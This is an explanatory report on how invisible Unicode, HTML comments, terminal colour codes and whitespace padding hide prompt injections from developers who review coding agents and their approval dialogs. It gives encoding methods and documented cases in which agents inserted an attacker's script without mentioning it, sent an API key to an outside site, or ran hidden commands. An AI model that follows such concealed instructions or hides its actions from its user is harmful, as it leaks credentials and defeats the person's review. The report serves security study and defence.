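# Hidden Text and Unseen Data in AI Coding Tools: How Interfaces Conceal Content from the People Reviewing It

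## Why a user and a coding agent can see different text

A coding agent is a language model that reads files and runs commands or other tools on a developer's behalf. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the agent mode in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). The developer types a request in ordinary language, such as to fix a failing test, and the agent searches the project, edits the code and runs the test again. The developer follows this work on a screen, in an editor, a terminal or the code-hosting site GitHub, while the agent works on the text as the computer stores it.

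The text on the screen usually matches the stored text so closely that nobody has to think about the difference. But an attacker can make them differ, and then a person who carefully reads everything on the screen may miss a sentence that the model receives, or approve a command without seeing all of it.

### One request from start to finish

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes what happens when a developer using VS Code asks the agent what a particular GitHub issue contains. (An issue is a bug report or request attached to a software project.) Along with the question, the editor sends the model relevant files from the open project, details about the user and the files in use, and the definitions of every available tool. All of this makes up the model's context, the text from which it produces its next output.

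Codex builds its context in a similar way. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), it first inserts a description of what the agent may access, then standing instructions gathered from several places, then the current folder and command-line shell. The user's own message comes last. The user has therefore written only a small part of what the model reads, and the ordinary interface does not reliably show the rest. In VS Code, for example, GitHub says the best way to inspect the context is to route the editor's network traffic through a proxy and read the raw request.

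Some of the tool definitions in that context come from servers run by strangers. Agents discover and call these servers' tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released as open source in November 2024. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, calls it the standard way of connecting agents to external tools and data. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month in July 2026. The agent's program requests a server's list of tools, and the server returns a name, a description and a specification of the inputs for each one. A weather server, for example, might offer a tool that takes a city name and returns the current weather there. Whoever runs the server writes the description, and the program passes it straight into the model's context, where the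 model uses it to decide when the tool would help.

After processing this input, the model either answers the user or produces a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding program to run a command or service with specified arguments. In the example, the model calls a tool that fetches the issue from GitHub's MCP server. The model can only output text, so the program carries out the fetch.

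Before the program acts, it may show an approval dialog, where the user allows or refuses a tool call or the installation of a tool. Under the default setting described in VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the user must confirm any action that their settings do not already approve, and is supposed to review the tool's name and inputs first. For terminal commands, VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development* says the dialog shows the exact command the agent would run. Seeing a tool call's inputs may take an extra step, since VS Code's *Use tools with agents* tells users to expand the dialog to review them.

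Many tool calls run without a confirmation dialog. VS Code lets the agent read files without asking because, as GitHub points out, asking about every call would be tedious. Claude Code goes further with an automatic mode in which a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic has made this the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions, and only the manual mode routinely asks a person about edits and commands. VS Code has comparable settings, including one that runs every tool call without confirmation. A person therefore checks an action only when a dialog appears, and the value of that check depends on what the dialog displays.

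After the call runs, the program appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in a single turn.

Prompt injection usually enters through the returning output. It consists of instructions planted in content a model reads, meant to make it act for someone other than its user. A stranger wrote the fetched issue, and some of it may be addressed to the agent. VS Code keeps the user's message and the tool's output in separate, labeled fields, but GitHub explains that the service behind the editor blends them into one text for the model. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) explains that a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream and has no reliable way to tell them apart. In tests from May 2025, GitHub's researcher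 found that tool output could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 into doing something the user had not asked for. Those models are old now, and we can infer little about current ones from their failure rates, but the problem of a single text stream extends beyond any one model's training.

Exfiltration, which means moving private data somewhere its owner did not authorise, happens at the other end of the cycle, when a call runs. A redirected agent still has its user's access, so it can read a private file and put the contents in a web request, a message or an argument to another tool. A March 2026 post on how servers label their tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026) discusses the programmer Simon Willison's three conditions for exfiltration: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. A coding agent with an unrestricted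 command line and a stranger's issue in its context meets all three. Users also combine tools from several servers in one session, so a tool that is harmless alone can supply the missing condition.

### Two routes from one string

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard for nearly all modern text, assigns each character a number called a code point. Some Unicode characters have no visible shape and control the text around them.

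Rendering is the process of turning stored numbers into what appears on a screen. *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson's paper on misleading source code, breaks this process into steps. Software interprets the stored bytes as code points, looks up the corresponding characters, resolves the control characters, and draws the shapes that the chosen font provides. The application can also hide text. A web page may leave out comments meant for editors, and a dialog may collapse a long argument or cut it off at the edge of a box.

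Text reaches the model without going through any of these stages, so fonts and window edges don't affect what it receives. A tokenizer converts the text into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary, and the model computes on those. *Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on protecting web content from AI crawlers, explains that a character that is invisible on screen can still become one or more tokens and so affect the model's input.

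If someone inserts a zero-width space, a harmless invisible character with the code point U+200B, after the second letter of "total", an ordinary editor still shows five letters, but the file holds six characters. A program that compares this word with the usual spelling will report that they differ, an effect Boucher and Anderson describe for text inside source code. The tokenizer will also receive all six characters. No component has malfunctioned, and for some characters the standards lead one to expect a blank display. Unicode's technical standard on emoji states that software unfamiliar with a group called tag characters will show them as invisible.

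How text appears on screen also varies between programs, so one reviewer may see signs of a hidden character that a colleague opening the same file does not. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of hidden marks in text, reports that a zero-width space inside an Arabic word leaves the letters joined under some text-shaping software but visibly breaks the join under other software. A character missing from the reader's fonts may appear as an empty box.

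MCP, the protocol that carries the text, does not require what the user sees to match what the model receives. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, observes that independent pieces of code handle the approval view and the delivery of tool descriptions to the model, and that nothing makes their contents match. The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), says that a human "SHOULD" be able to deny tool calls and that programs "SHOULD" show the inputs before sending them. In such documents, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. The specification also lets each application design its own user interface. It describes a tool's description as "human-readable", but an application can give the model the whole description and show the human only a summary.

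An attack does not necessarily succeed when hidden text reaches the model. The model may fail to decode the hidden characters, or it may decode the message and not act on it. In either case, a reviewer who never saw the text could not object to it.

### Hidden on the way in and hidden on the way out

The mismatch creates two problems, and they call for different repairs.

An attacker can hide instructions in a coding agent's input so that the model receives them but the person doesn't see them. This happens when the person reads the source material on a web page, in an editor, or on a tool's installation screen that doesn't display all of the text. Nakibly and Babo write that a maintainer and an agent "read two different documents" when a bug report looks routine on GitHub's website but its raw text contains a comment, addressed to the project's agent, that the site doesn't display.

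When a coding agent acts, the hidden content is part of the action. The approval dialog may omit an argument that carries data out, or it may show one command while the computer receives another. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reported that the confirmation dialog in Cursor, a coding editor, omitted part of a tool's input even when expanded. By this point the model has already produced the action, and the recipient that matters is often a command interpreter or an outside server. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on securing coding agents, applies older research on misleading source code to command approval, where an operator may authorise something other than the command displayed.

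Either problem can occur without the other. An attacker can write instructions in plain letters in an issue that the user never opens, and the agent can still send data out in an argument that the dialog collapses. A hidden instruction may also lead to a command that the dialog displays in full, which an attentive user will refuse. Marking every invisible character in the editor would therefore not fix a dialog that truncates arguments.

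In VS Code's older "Local" agent sessions, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027, the user must approve a web page request and its response separately. The first approval guards against sending data to an untrusted site, and the second guards against instructions in the returned page.

### The attacker and the reviewer

The attacker considered here is an outsider who can supply text but cannot log in to the developer's machine, alter the editor or retrain the model. Boucher and Anderson assumed much the same position for attacks on source code. Their attacker proposes a change to a project or one of its dependencies, or posts sample code that others will copy. With coding agents, the attacker can also put text in any issue, comment, email, calendar entry or MCP tool description that an agent will read.

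Who an attack harms depends largely on who can write in a given place and whose agent reads it. Nakibly and Babo contrast GitHub issues and comments with README files. Anyone with an account can write an issue or comment, and the project's own agents read it, often while holding credentials that can change the project. A project's maintainers write its README, the introductory file on its front page, and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users. A tool server is similar to a README because its operator writes for the agents of people who chose to connect. The operator may still be dishonest, and the March 2026 MCP post warns that a server can label a tool as read-only and delete files with it.

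This section assumes a user who reviews in good faith, reading what the screen shows and refusing any action they recognise as harmful. Real users get tired and approve actions without reading them, which is a serious problem, but setting it aside makes it possible to judge the display separately. If an attentive reviewer approves the theft of a password because the dialog left the password out, more attention would not have helped.

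### From misleading code to misleading prompts

Deceptive characters are much older than coding agents. Boucher and Anderson cite a fraud from July 2000 that imitated paypal.com by replacing the final lowercase "l" with a capital "I". On 1 November 2021, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trojan Source* (2021) announced their own method for deceiving programmers. Unicode has control characters that change the direction of text, because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. The two researchers used them to display source code in a different order from the one a compiler processes, so a reviewer could approve a program different from the one the computer would run. The announcement followed a 99-day embargo that gave software makers time to respond, and Boucher and Anderson (2023), in *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, asked editors and code-hosting sites to mark such characters with symbols or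 warnings. Their work had grown out of earlier experiments on fooling language-processing systems. On 11 January 2024, by Cisco's account, the security researcher Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT could follow instructions written in tag characters, which mirror the ordinary English keyboard characters and are normally invisible. In his demonstration, innocent-looking pasted text made ChatGPT generate an image. Within days, Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, added that models could also write such text, and that it could deceive a person asked to approve an action. OpenAI later fixed the behaviour Goodside had found, according to Embrace The Red's *HackSpaceCon New Important Instructions*, but even after that fix, attacking a language model required different work from attacking a compiler. Boucher and Anderson had to arrange their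 characters so that the result was still a valid program, and compilers ignore comments. A language model reads comments too, so an attacker can hide a sentence there without any programming.

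## Four ways text disappears from the screen

An attacker has four ways to keep a sentence in the stored text but off the reviewer's screen. The sentence can be written in characters that have no visible shape. It can sit in a part of the markup that the page doesn't display. Styling or terminal codes can blend it into the background or cover it with other text. Or it can lie past the edge of the box meant to display it. All four rely on ordinary rules of text display, most of which are hard to remove because they exist for good reasons.

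### Characters without a shape

The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the Unicode standard, recommends that a program with no font for a letter draw a box in its place, because drawing nothing would suggest to readers that the letter isn't in the text. For unsupported format characters, which affect the text around them, it recommends drawing nothing. A zero-width joiner, for example, makes neighbouring letters connect. It has no shape of its own, so software that can't connect the letters should show nothing in its place.

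Unicode uses a property called Default_Ignorable_Code_Point to mark characters that software should hide by default. The property covers almost all format characters, all variation selectors and several whole ranges, including U+E0000 to U+E0FFF. It applies to all 4,096 code points in that range, even those with no character assigned yet, so software that follows the rule will hide those too.

The consortium is stricter about control characters, a set of codes inherited from older computers that includes the tab and the line feed. A program that can't interpret a control character should show a visible mark, because hiding the character could create security problems. Format characters are invisible by default, but a program may offer a "Show Hidden" mode that gives each one a symbol.

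The tag characters in Goodside's demonstration mirror ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, they were first intended to label the language of a passage in plain text. This proved complicated and unnecessary, so the consortium deprecated them in version 5.1 of the standard. It reinstated most of them in version 8.0 in anticipation of some other use, and since version 9.0 they have spelled out region codes inside certain flag emoji. Officially, they never express "textual content itself", but no step in drawing text enforces that, so anyone can use them to write an English sentence that is invisible on the screen.

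Zero-width characters sit between letters and affect how text is laid out. The zero-width space, U+200B, marks a place where a line may break, which is useful in Thai and Khmer because they don't put visible spaces between words. The word joiner, U+2060, prevents a break. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner, U+200D and U+200C, control whether adjacent letters connect. The Unicode Consortium warns against taking "zero width" too literally for U+200B, since software that stretches a line to fit the margins may add a little space there.

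Variation selectors change the look of the character before them, for instance by turning a plain symbol into a colour emoji. A selector has no visible effect unless the Unicode Consortium lists its combination with that character. There are 256 selectors, one for each value a byte can take, so each can stand for one byte of arbitrary data. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* credits this trick to Paul Butler and adds that the selectors do not seem to need an emoji in front of them.

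### The word "Hi", written invisibly

In Unicode, the letters of "Hi" are U+0048 and U+0069. Adding E0000 to each number gives the matching tag characters, U+E0048 and U+E0069. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode as bytes, uses one byte for an ASCII letter but four for any code point above U+FFFF. The invisible "Hi" therefore has two characters, like the visible one, but takes up 8 bytes instead of 2.

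Zero-width binary encodes text with only two invisible characters, one for 0 and the other for 1. In binary, H is 01001000 and i is 01101001, so "Hi" becomes sixteen invisible characters. Embrace The Red's version uses two mathematical symbols, "invisible times" and "invisible plus", which take three bytes each in UTF-8. The word therefore takes 48 bytes, six times as much as the tag version. Rehberger, who writes the blog, concedes that the method is wasteful. He wanted to demonstrate that any data can be encoded with just two invisible characters, so blocking the tag range alone leaves other ways to hide the same message.

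| How "Hi" is written | Characters visible | Code points stored | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tag characters | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Variation selectors, one per byte | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Zero-width binary | 0 | 16 | 48 |

Comparing the visible length with the number of code points exposes all three invisible versions, even when the hidden part sits inside visible text. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* offers a harmless test file. A browser shows only a left bracket followed by a right bracket, but a script that lists every code point finds fourteen, because twelve tag characters between the brackets spell "Language Log". One reader listed the file's 51 bytes. The tag characters take up 48 of them, and the brackets and a final line break take up the other three.

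A mismatch between the counts of visible symbols and code points or bytes is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that anyone is hiding a message. The flag of Wales is a normal emoji that appears as one symbol but consists of seven code points, or 28 bytes. According to shkspr.mobi's *quirks and limitations of emoji flags* (2019), they are a black flag, five tag letters (G, B, W, L and S) and a closing "cancel tag".

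### Which characters vanish, and where

In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) looked for invisible characters they could use to mark documents, so that the owners could later check whether someone had trained a model on them. They displayed each of the 235 code points that Unicode classes as control or format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. After they discarded any that drew a shape or disturbed the layout, 130 remained, or about 55%.

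The researchers warn that the 130 characters may not be invisible in every context. Some affect the layout only in right-to-left text, and others may produce a shape or a gap in certain browsers or editors. The researchers dropped nine characters that control text direction and used the remaining 121 in their experiments.

The test left out all 256 variation selectors because Unicode classes them as combining marks, so the figure of 130 isn't a complete count of Unicode's invisible characters. The test also didn't include a code editor or an approval dialog, so its results don't show what a particular coding tool would hide.

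Readers of Language Log discovered the same dependence on context by accident in October 2024, when they opened the file with the two brackets. Chrome on one reader's Mac showed only the brackets. Safari on a Mac also hid the message but made one bracket slightly larger than the other. Several people using Windows saw a line of accented letters and odd symbols between the brackets. Another reader explained that their software had decoded the file using an older text encoding, which turned each byte into a separate character. This error gave them a better chance of noticing the hidden text than readers whose software decoded the file correctly.

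Invisible characters also often survive copying. Li and colleagues inserted their 130 characters into posts and documents on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, and recovered every one, although the first two sites returned some in an escaped form. From PDF files, they recovered only 20 characters with one font and 2 with another. The GitHub result matters most for coding agents, which routinely read issues and project files there. The characters can also lengthen a model's input considerably. In the tokenizer of RoBERTa, an older language model, 95 of the 130 characters added four tokens each. These figures don't show whether a model understands or obeys a hidden message.

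### Text in a misleading order

Bidirectional control characters are invisible and change the order in which text appears on the screen, without hiding any of it. Boucher and Anderson used them in their attack on source code.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) gives an example in Rust. A line of code appears on screen to shift the binary digits of a number eight places to the right, but the stored line shifts them eight places to the left. The shift operator is two angle brackets, and an invisible right-to-left mark on each side of it makes the display reverse their direction. If the number is 256, a reviewer would expect 1, but the computer produces 65,536.

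Deleting the controls would not fix every such case. Another of the consortium's examples, a loop that appears to run through the Hebrew alphabet from the first letter to the last, contains none. Because Hebrew letters run from right to left, the display swaps the two ends of the range. The stored range starts at the last letter and ends at the first, so the loop never runs. Comparing the visible length with the number of code points would not reveal the problem, since the two match.

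Line breaks can cause similar confusion. Unicode has several characters that end a line, and an editor and a programming language may recognise different ones. In the consortium's example, the editor shows a comment on one line and a safety check on the next. The compiler does not recognise the character between them as a line break, so it treats the check as part of the comment and ignores it.

### Ordinary writing that needs invisible characters

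The simplest response would be to delete every invisible character before anyone reads the text. But this would damage a lot of honest writing.

The Persian word for "update", roughly *be-ruz* in Latin letters, contains an invisible character called a zero-width non-joiner. The Unicode Consortium points out that if a program removes this character, the remaining letters join differently and spell the name Behrooz. Persian typists have a key for the non-joiner, and the Iranian national standard calls it a "pseudo space".

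In Indic scripts, the joiner and non-joiner determine how a consonant combines with the next. A joiner can produce a shortened "half-form" of the consonant, while a non-joiner can keep the two from merging. The Unicode Consortium allows search tools and spell-checkers to ignore these characters in most languages, but warns that filtering them blindly in Indic text may erase distinctions that matter to the writer. Chinese, Japanese and Korean text needs variation selectors to preserve variants of some characters that software might otherwise replace with the common form. There are 1,002 standard combinations for this purpose.

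Emoji depend on invisible characters too. The Unicode Consortium's draft *Unicode Emoji* (2026) describes how they work. A variation selector sets whether a symbol appears in its plain or colour version. A zero-width joiner combines several emoji into one, so that a black flag and a skull and crossbones become a pirate flag. On a device that doesn't support the combination, the flag and the skull appear side by side, and the user can't tell that the sender meant a single picture.

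There is much less reason to leave tag characters in text than non-joiners, which everyday Persian spelling uses in the middle of words. The only approved use of tag characters is inside emoji, where the run of tags must follow a visible emoji and end with the cancel tag. Emojipedia's *Emoji Flags Approved For England, Scotland, Wales* reported that the flags of those three countries were the first to use the system, and most devices supported no others as of 2019, according to shkspr.mobi. The 2026 draft also reserves the capital tag letters for future extensions, so the invisible "H" in the greeting above does not belong to any current emoji.

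### Markup that the page leaves out

Attackers can also hide text without unusual characters. HTML, the language of web pages, lets an author write comments that browsers don't display. The greeting could appear in a page's source as `<!-- Hi -->`. A browser reads the source and builds a tree of the page's parts, including the comment, but draws only the parts meant for readers. All eleven of the comment's characters are on an English keyboard, so a scanner that looks for invisible Unicode won't detect it.

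This matters for coding agents because people write GitHub issues in Markdown, a light markup language that permits HTML comments. The website shows the formatted page, while an agent that requests the issue through GitHub's programming interface can receive the source. This is why the maintainer and the agent in Nakibly and Babo's example read different documents. Comments are the most convenient place to hide text, but the formatted page also shows a link's label without its address, and normally shows an image without its attached description.

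All of these have ordinary uses. Maintainers put hidden comments in issue templates to tell contributors what to fill in, and automated accounts use them to mark their own posts so they can find and update them later.

Comments are easier to uncover than invisible characters. A reviewer who opens the raw text in an editor will see the whole comment, whereas tag characters may stay invisible there too. But nothing on the formatted page gives the reviewer a reason to look. Comparing the length of the raw text with that of the page doesn't help much either. Markdown source is usually longer than the formatted page, since every link and bold word adds characters that the reader never sees.

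### Styling and terminal codes

A web page can also hide text by making it white on a white background, too small to read, or transparent. Programs that extract a page's text for a model often discard the styling and keep the words. A character count does not reveal white text, because the browser draws every character stored in the file, but without contrast. A person can sometimes find such text by selecting the whole page, which puts a coloured highlight behind it. Web designers also use these techniques legitimately, to hide some labels visually while letting screen-reading software speak them to blind users.

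Terminals style text using control codes, which a program sends in the same stream as the text itself. These codes can change the colour of the text, move the cursor or erase a line. Many begin with the escape character and continue with ordinary letters and digits. Unicode does not specify what they mean. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of an escape character followed by the letter A. Software that converts text has to pass both characters along unchanged, and the receiving program interprets the A as either a letter or part of a command.

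Developers often see this effect in progress counters. An installer prints "10%", moves the cursor back to the start of the line, and prints "20%" over it. At the end, the screen shows only "100%", but a saved copy of the raw output contains every number. If a coding agent ran the installer and captured its output, the model could receive all of them. An attacker could use the same commands to print a sentence and then cover it with harmless text.

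The consortium's advice to show a visible mark for control characters doesn't help here, because it applies to programs that can't interpret them, and a terminal interprets them and carries out the command. A coding agent that runs in a terminal also draws its approval dialogs with the same control characters. If it prints a tool call's arguments without first neutralising any control characters in them, those arguments can change how the dialog looks.

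### Text beyond the edge of the field

The last method, whitespace padding, uses a long enough row of ordinary spaces to push whatever follows it out of view. Unlike zero-width characters, spaces take up room on the line. The Unicode Consortium classes the space as a graphic character whose shape has "no pixels turned on".

Suppose a dialog displays a tool call's 400-character argument in a single-line field that is 60 columns wide and doesn't wrap. The field shows only the first 60 characters. If the argument consists of a harmless 20-character description, 378 spaces and then "Hi", the reviewer sees the description followed by 40 blank columns, which looks like a short, complete entry. The field would also cut off 400 characters of normal prose, but probably in the middle of a sentence, which would give the reviewer a reason to scroll.

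How much text a reviewer sees depends on how the field handles long lines and spaces. If it wraps at 60 columns, the same argument fills seven lines, and a box that fits three shows 180 characters, or 45%. An attacker could then use line breaks to push text below the bottom of the box. Web pages normally collapse a run of ordinary spaces into one, which would bring "Hi" back into view beside the description. Fields for code and commands usually preserve spacing because it can affect what the code does, and developers have to check those fields before approving an action.

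We know from the display rules alone that padding can hide text in any field that preserves spaces and cuts off long lines. Invariant Labs' report on Cursor describes a real case in which the coding tool's confirmation dialog left out part of a tool's input. We can't tell from the display rules or this one report how often attackers pad text on purpose.

Whitespace encoding represents data by the choice or number of spaces, tabs or zero-width characters, as in the sixteen-character version of "Hi". It is easy to confuse with padding because both can leave a suspicious stretch of blanks in a file, but the blanks in padding don't encode data. The same bits would also fit into sixteen ordinary spaces and tabs at the end of a line, with a space for 0 and a tab for 1. That version takes 16 bytes instead of 48, because UTF-8 stores each space or tab in one byte.

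Embrace The Red published a working encoder and decoder for hidden text, and Rehberger got ChatGPT 4.5 to produce the zero-width binary form using a tool for running code. Results were mixed when chatbots had no such tool. The demonstration used a chatbot that is now old, but it shows that text can be hidden this way. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, describes scripts that carry malicious code in invisible characters and reconstruct it when they run. The script does the decoding without a language model, so the entry doesn't show how common the technique is against coding agents.

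A reviewer can tell padding from encoding by deleting the blanks from a copy of the text. Words hidden by padding move into view, in plain English that a model could have read directly, while an encoded message disappears along with the blanks. A tool could do the same automatically by collapsing every run of whitespace, but it would have to keep the original, because Python uses indentation to group lines and would run the altered code differently or reject it.

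## Product demonstrations: hidden instructions that coding tools followed

In 2025 several security researchers tested whether commercial coding agents would follow instructions that their users couldn't see. They hid text in a file or in a tool's output, gave the agent an ordinary task and recorded what it did. Most of these agents have since changed. In several cases the researcher and the vendor disagreed about whether there was anything to fix.

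### A rules file with a second set of instructions

Coding agents start each session with standing instructions, some of which can come from a project's rules file. The file might ask for a certain coding style or name the libraries a team prefers. Developers write rules files themselves or copy them from public collections. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) described how an attacker could exploit this practice. Karliner's company, Pillar Security, named the method the Rules File Backdoor.

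A developer who opened Pillar's test file saw a short rule about writing good HTML, but the agent received a longer one. According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, the hidden part contained instructions to add an external script at the end of every file and not to mention it. It described the script as a security measure required by company policy. When Pillar's researchers asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page, it added a script from a site under the attacker's control and did not mention it in its reply, and GitHub Copilot did the same.

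Karliner found that the characters stayed invisible on the page where GitHub users approve a proposed change to a project, so the file could also have passed a review. An attacker could offer the file to a popular project, whose maintainer would see only the harmless rule. Once accepted, the file would affect the sessions of everyone on the team, and often those of people who had made their own copies of the project. Karliner's article also contains hidden text. One link title in its reference list ends with invisible tag characters that spell a prank request to any model reading the page.

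The developer had a second chance to catch the attack, because the script appeared as ordinary text in the generated web page. A developer reading a twenty-line page would probably notice it, but might miss it when skimming a large change, especially if the agent had not mentioned it.

Both vendors replied that the responsibility lay with users. Cursor decided on 6 March 2025 that the risk was the users' responsibility, and it held to that two days later, after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub answered on 12 March, the day Pillar reported the problem to it, that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. In Karliner's account, neither vendor explained how a user could have reviewed the invisible part of the rules file.

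On 1 May GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. Karliner's timeline records no change in Cursor. GitHub now filters hidden characters out of issues and comments before passing them to Copilot cloud agent, which can push changes to a repository on its own. GitHub's documentation on these risks doesn't mention rules files, so it doesn't show whether Pillar's original method still works.

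GitHub gives HTML comments as an example of what it filters. Omer Mayraz of Legit Security had used such comments against Copilot Chat, a different Copilot product. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes how he combined them with a bypass of one of GitHub's browser security policies. This let him extract AWS keys and undisclosed security bugs from private repositories, and influence the answers Copilot gave to other users.

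### Tag characters in three coding agents

Rehberger's 2025 series, the Month of AI Bugs, covered several coding agents that followed instructions written in tag characters. The three cases below differ in what the agent did and how much a careful reader could have noticed.

In Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, Rehberger tested Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph. A reviewer would have seen harmless text and a short phrase urging immediate action. The model also received the invisible tag characters that followed the phrase. Amp then searched the developer's environment variables, settings that programs read when they start and that often include passwords. It found an API key, placed it in a web address and requested that address, which delivered the key to whoever ran the site. Rehberger reported the problem to Sourcegraph on 14 June 2025, and the company fixed it quickly. As far as he could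 tell, the new version cleans the input.

Amazon Q Developer, a VS Code extension with more than a million downloads, had a similar weakness. The test file in Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* looked harmless in the editor, but the agent followed the invisible instructions in it. Rehberger combined this with a separate flaw in how the extension handled a file-search command, which let him run any code he liked on the developer's machine.

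He acknowledged that the Claude models behind Amazon Q sometimes refused to follow invisible instructions, and that the attack was less reliable than one in plain text. Placing a short visible phrase before the hidden text made the attack more likely to work, as it had with Amp. Because reviewers can see that phrase, both cases are weaker tests of whether a human would miss the attack. In the Amazon Q file, the phrase asked the agent to decode and run something, but nothing visible followed it, which is odd enough to make an attentive reader stop.

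Amazon's fix is less clear. Rehberger reported the problem on 5 July 2025. Amazon Web Services (AWS) told him that it had resolved the matter by 8 August and would issue no public advisory, but it published one on 7 October. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes a 17 July update that makes the extension ask for confirmation before it runs the affected commands. Rehberger had recommended removing the tag characters or adding other safeguards, such as human approval, and he later listed Amazon Q among the agents that deal with the problem inside the application. The AWS bulletin doesn't mention removing the characters. If confirmation is the only fix, the model still receives the hidden text, and the user's safety depends on what the approval dialog shows. AWS acknowledges that invisible characters could obscure the commands in some cases.

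In Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, Rehberger used a file that looked empty but contained instructions in invisible characters. Windsurf is a coding editor whose agent, Cascade, lets the user choose between models, and the result depended on that choice. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 selected, Cascade read the file and called its web tool. Windsurf's own model, SWE-1, seemed to detect the characters but could not yet interpret them as instructions.

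The one clue in the editor was its tiny preview pane, which displayed the text that the main window left blank. A developer would have had to look at this less obvious view to notice the text.

Rehberger sent Windsurf his report on 30 May 2025. The company acknowledged it a few days later but did not answer his further questions. After he began publishing the series, Windsurf contacted him and said it was looking to implement fixes. His post does not mention a completed fix. He also considered invisible instructions, which make an attack harder to notice, less severe than the agent's ability to call tools without asking, which lets the attack do damage.

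### White text in a terminal

In April 2025, researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits tested Claude Code 0.2.76 with an MCP tool that returned a dull description of the user's computers. The description included an instruction that Windows machines had to download Python packages from a particular server, which the researchers hid by using terminal codes to colour it white. They reported the results in *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP*.

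On a white terminal, the user saw a harmless-looking list without the sentence, but the model received the full text. When the user asked a related question, Claude recommended the server. If an attacker ran that server, a developer who followed the advice could install altered packages and pass them on in their own software. This went less far than what happened in Amp, because the developer still had to act on Claude's bad advice.

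The trick also relied on the user's colour scheme. The researchers made the letters white and left the background at the terminal's default, which they say is white in most terminals. On a dark background, the sentence would have been easy to read. The researchers also describe codes that overwrite or clear text, which don't depend on the colour scheme, but they report the model's response only for the white text.

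Trail of Bits found that Claude Code did not filter these codes in tool descriptions or output. Its article includes no reply from Anthropic. Claude Code has changed a great deal since, and two later updates address related problems. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records that version 2.1.113, from April 2026, began to display certain multi-line commands in full, "closing a UI-spoofing vector". On 30 October 2026, Anthropic also stopped users from approving a recently blocked call that they couldn't read in full. Both changes concern commands the agent issues, so it is unclear whether the Trail of Bits finding still holds and whether white text in a tool's output still disappears.

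### Who has to remove the hidden text

Google gave the firmest refusal, in a case involving an office assistant rather than a coding agent. The security company FireTail tested whether Gemini would read tag characters in a calendar invitation. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by FireTail researcher vict0ni, describes an event whose title appeared in the calendar as "Meeting". When Gemini read the event to the user, it added that the meeting was optional. In other versions, the hidden text replaced the organiser's identity or the meeting link in Gemini's account of the event. The recipient didn't have to accept the invitation first.

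FireTail reported this to Google on 18 September 2025, according to BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII Smuggling prompt injection vulnerability*. Google declined to treat it as a security bug. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes the company as saying the attack "can only result in social engineering", which means manipulating a person. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) interpreted this as making the user responsible. FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, advised organisations to switch off Gemini's automatic access to staff email and calendars until Google dealt with the problem.

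Google's label fits the calendar test reasonably well. Gemini passed on a false name or link, which would cause harm when a person believed it, and a suspicious user could check it against the calendar. But the label doesn't fit Amp, where the agent found the key and sent it away without persuading anyone. An assistant that can search email or call tools is closer to Amp than to a program that reads out the day's meetings, so Google's argument gets weaker as Gemini gets more tools.

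According to Rehberger, Anthropic also declined to change how its models handle these characters. The trade publication CSO repeats the company's reply to his earlier report, which said it was "unable to identify any security impact", and notes that Anthropic did not immediately respond to CSO's request for comment. Rehberger concluded that developers building on Claude would have to block the attack themselves. OpenAI was the only large vendor he knew of that removed the characters before they reached its models.

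A good practical argument for OpenAI's approach is that one filter protects every application that uses the model. Without such a filter, Rehberger had to contact Sourcegraph, Amazon and Windsurf separately, and got three different responses. The filter would also do little harm to legitimate text, which rarely needs tag characters.

But a model provider receives only text, so it can't check what the user's screen displayed, as the application can. Removing tag characters at the model would have prevented the three attacks in Rehberger's reports, but it would not have removed the white sentence in Claude Code or the comments in Copilot Chat, which both consisted of ordinary letters. Application developers would still have had to deal with those two.

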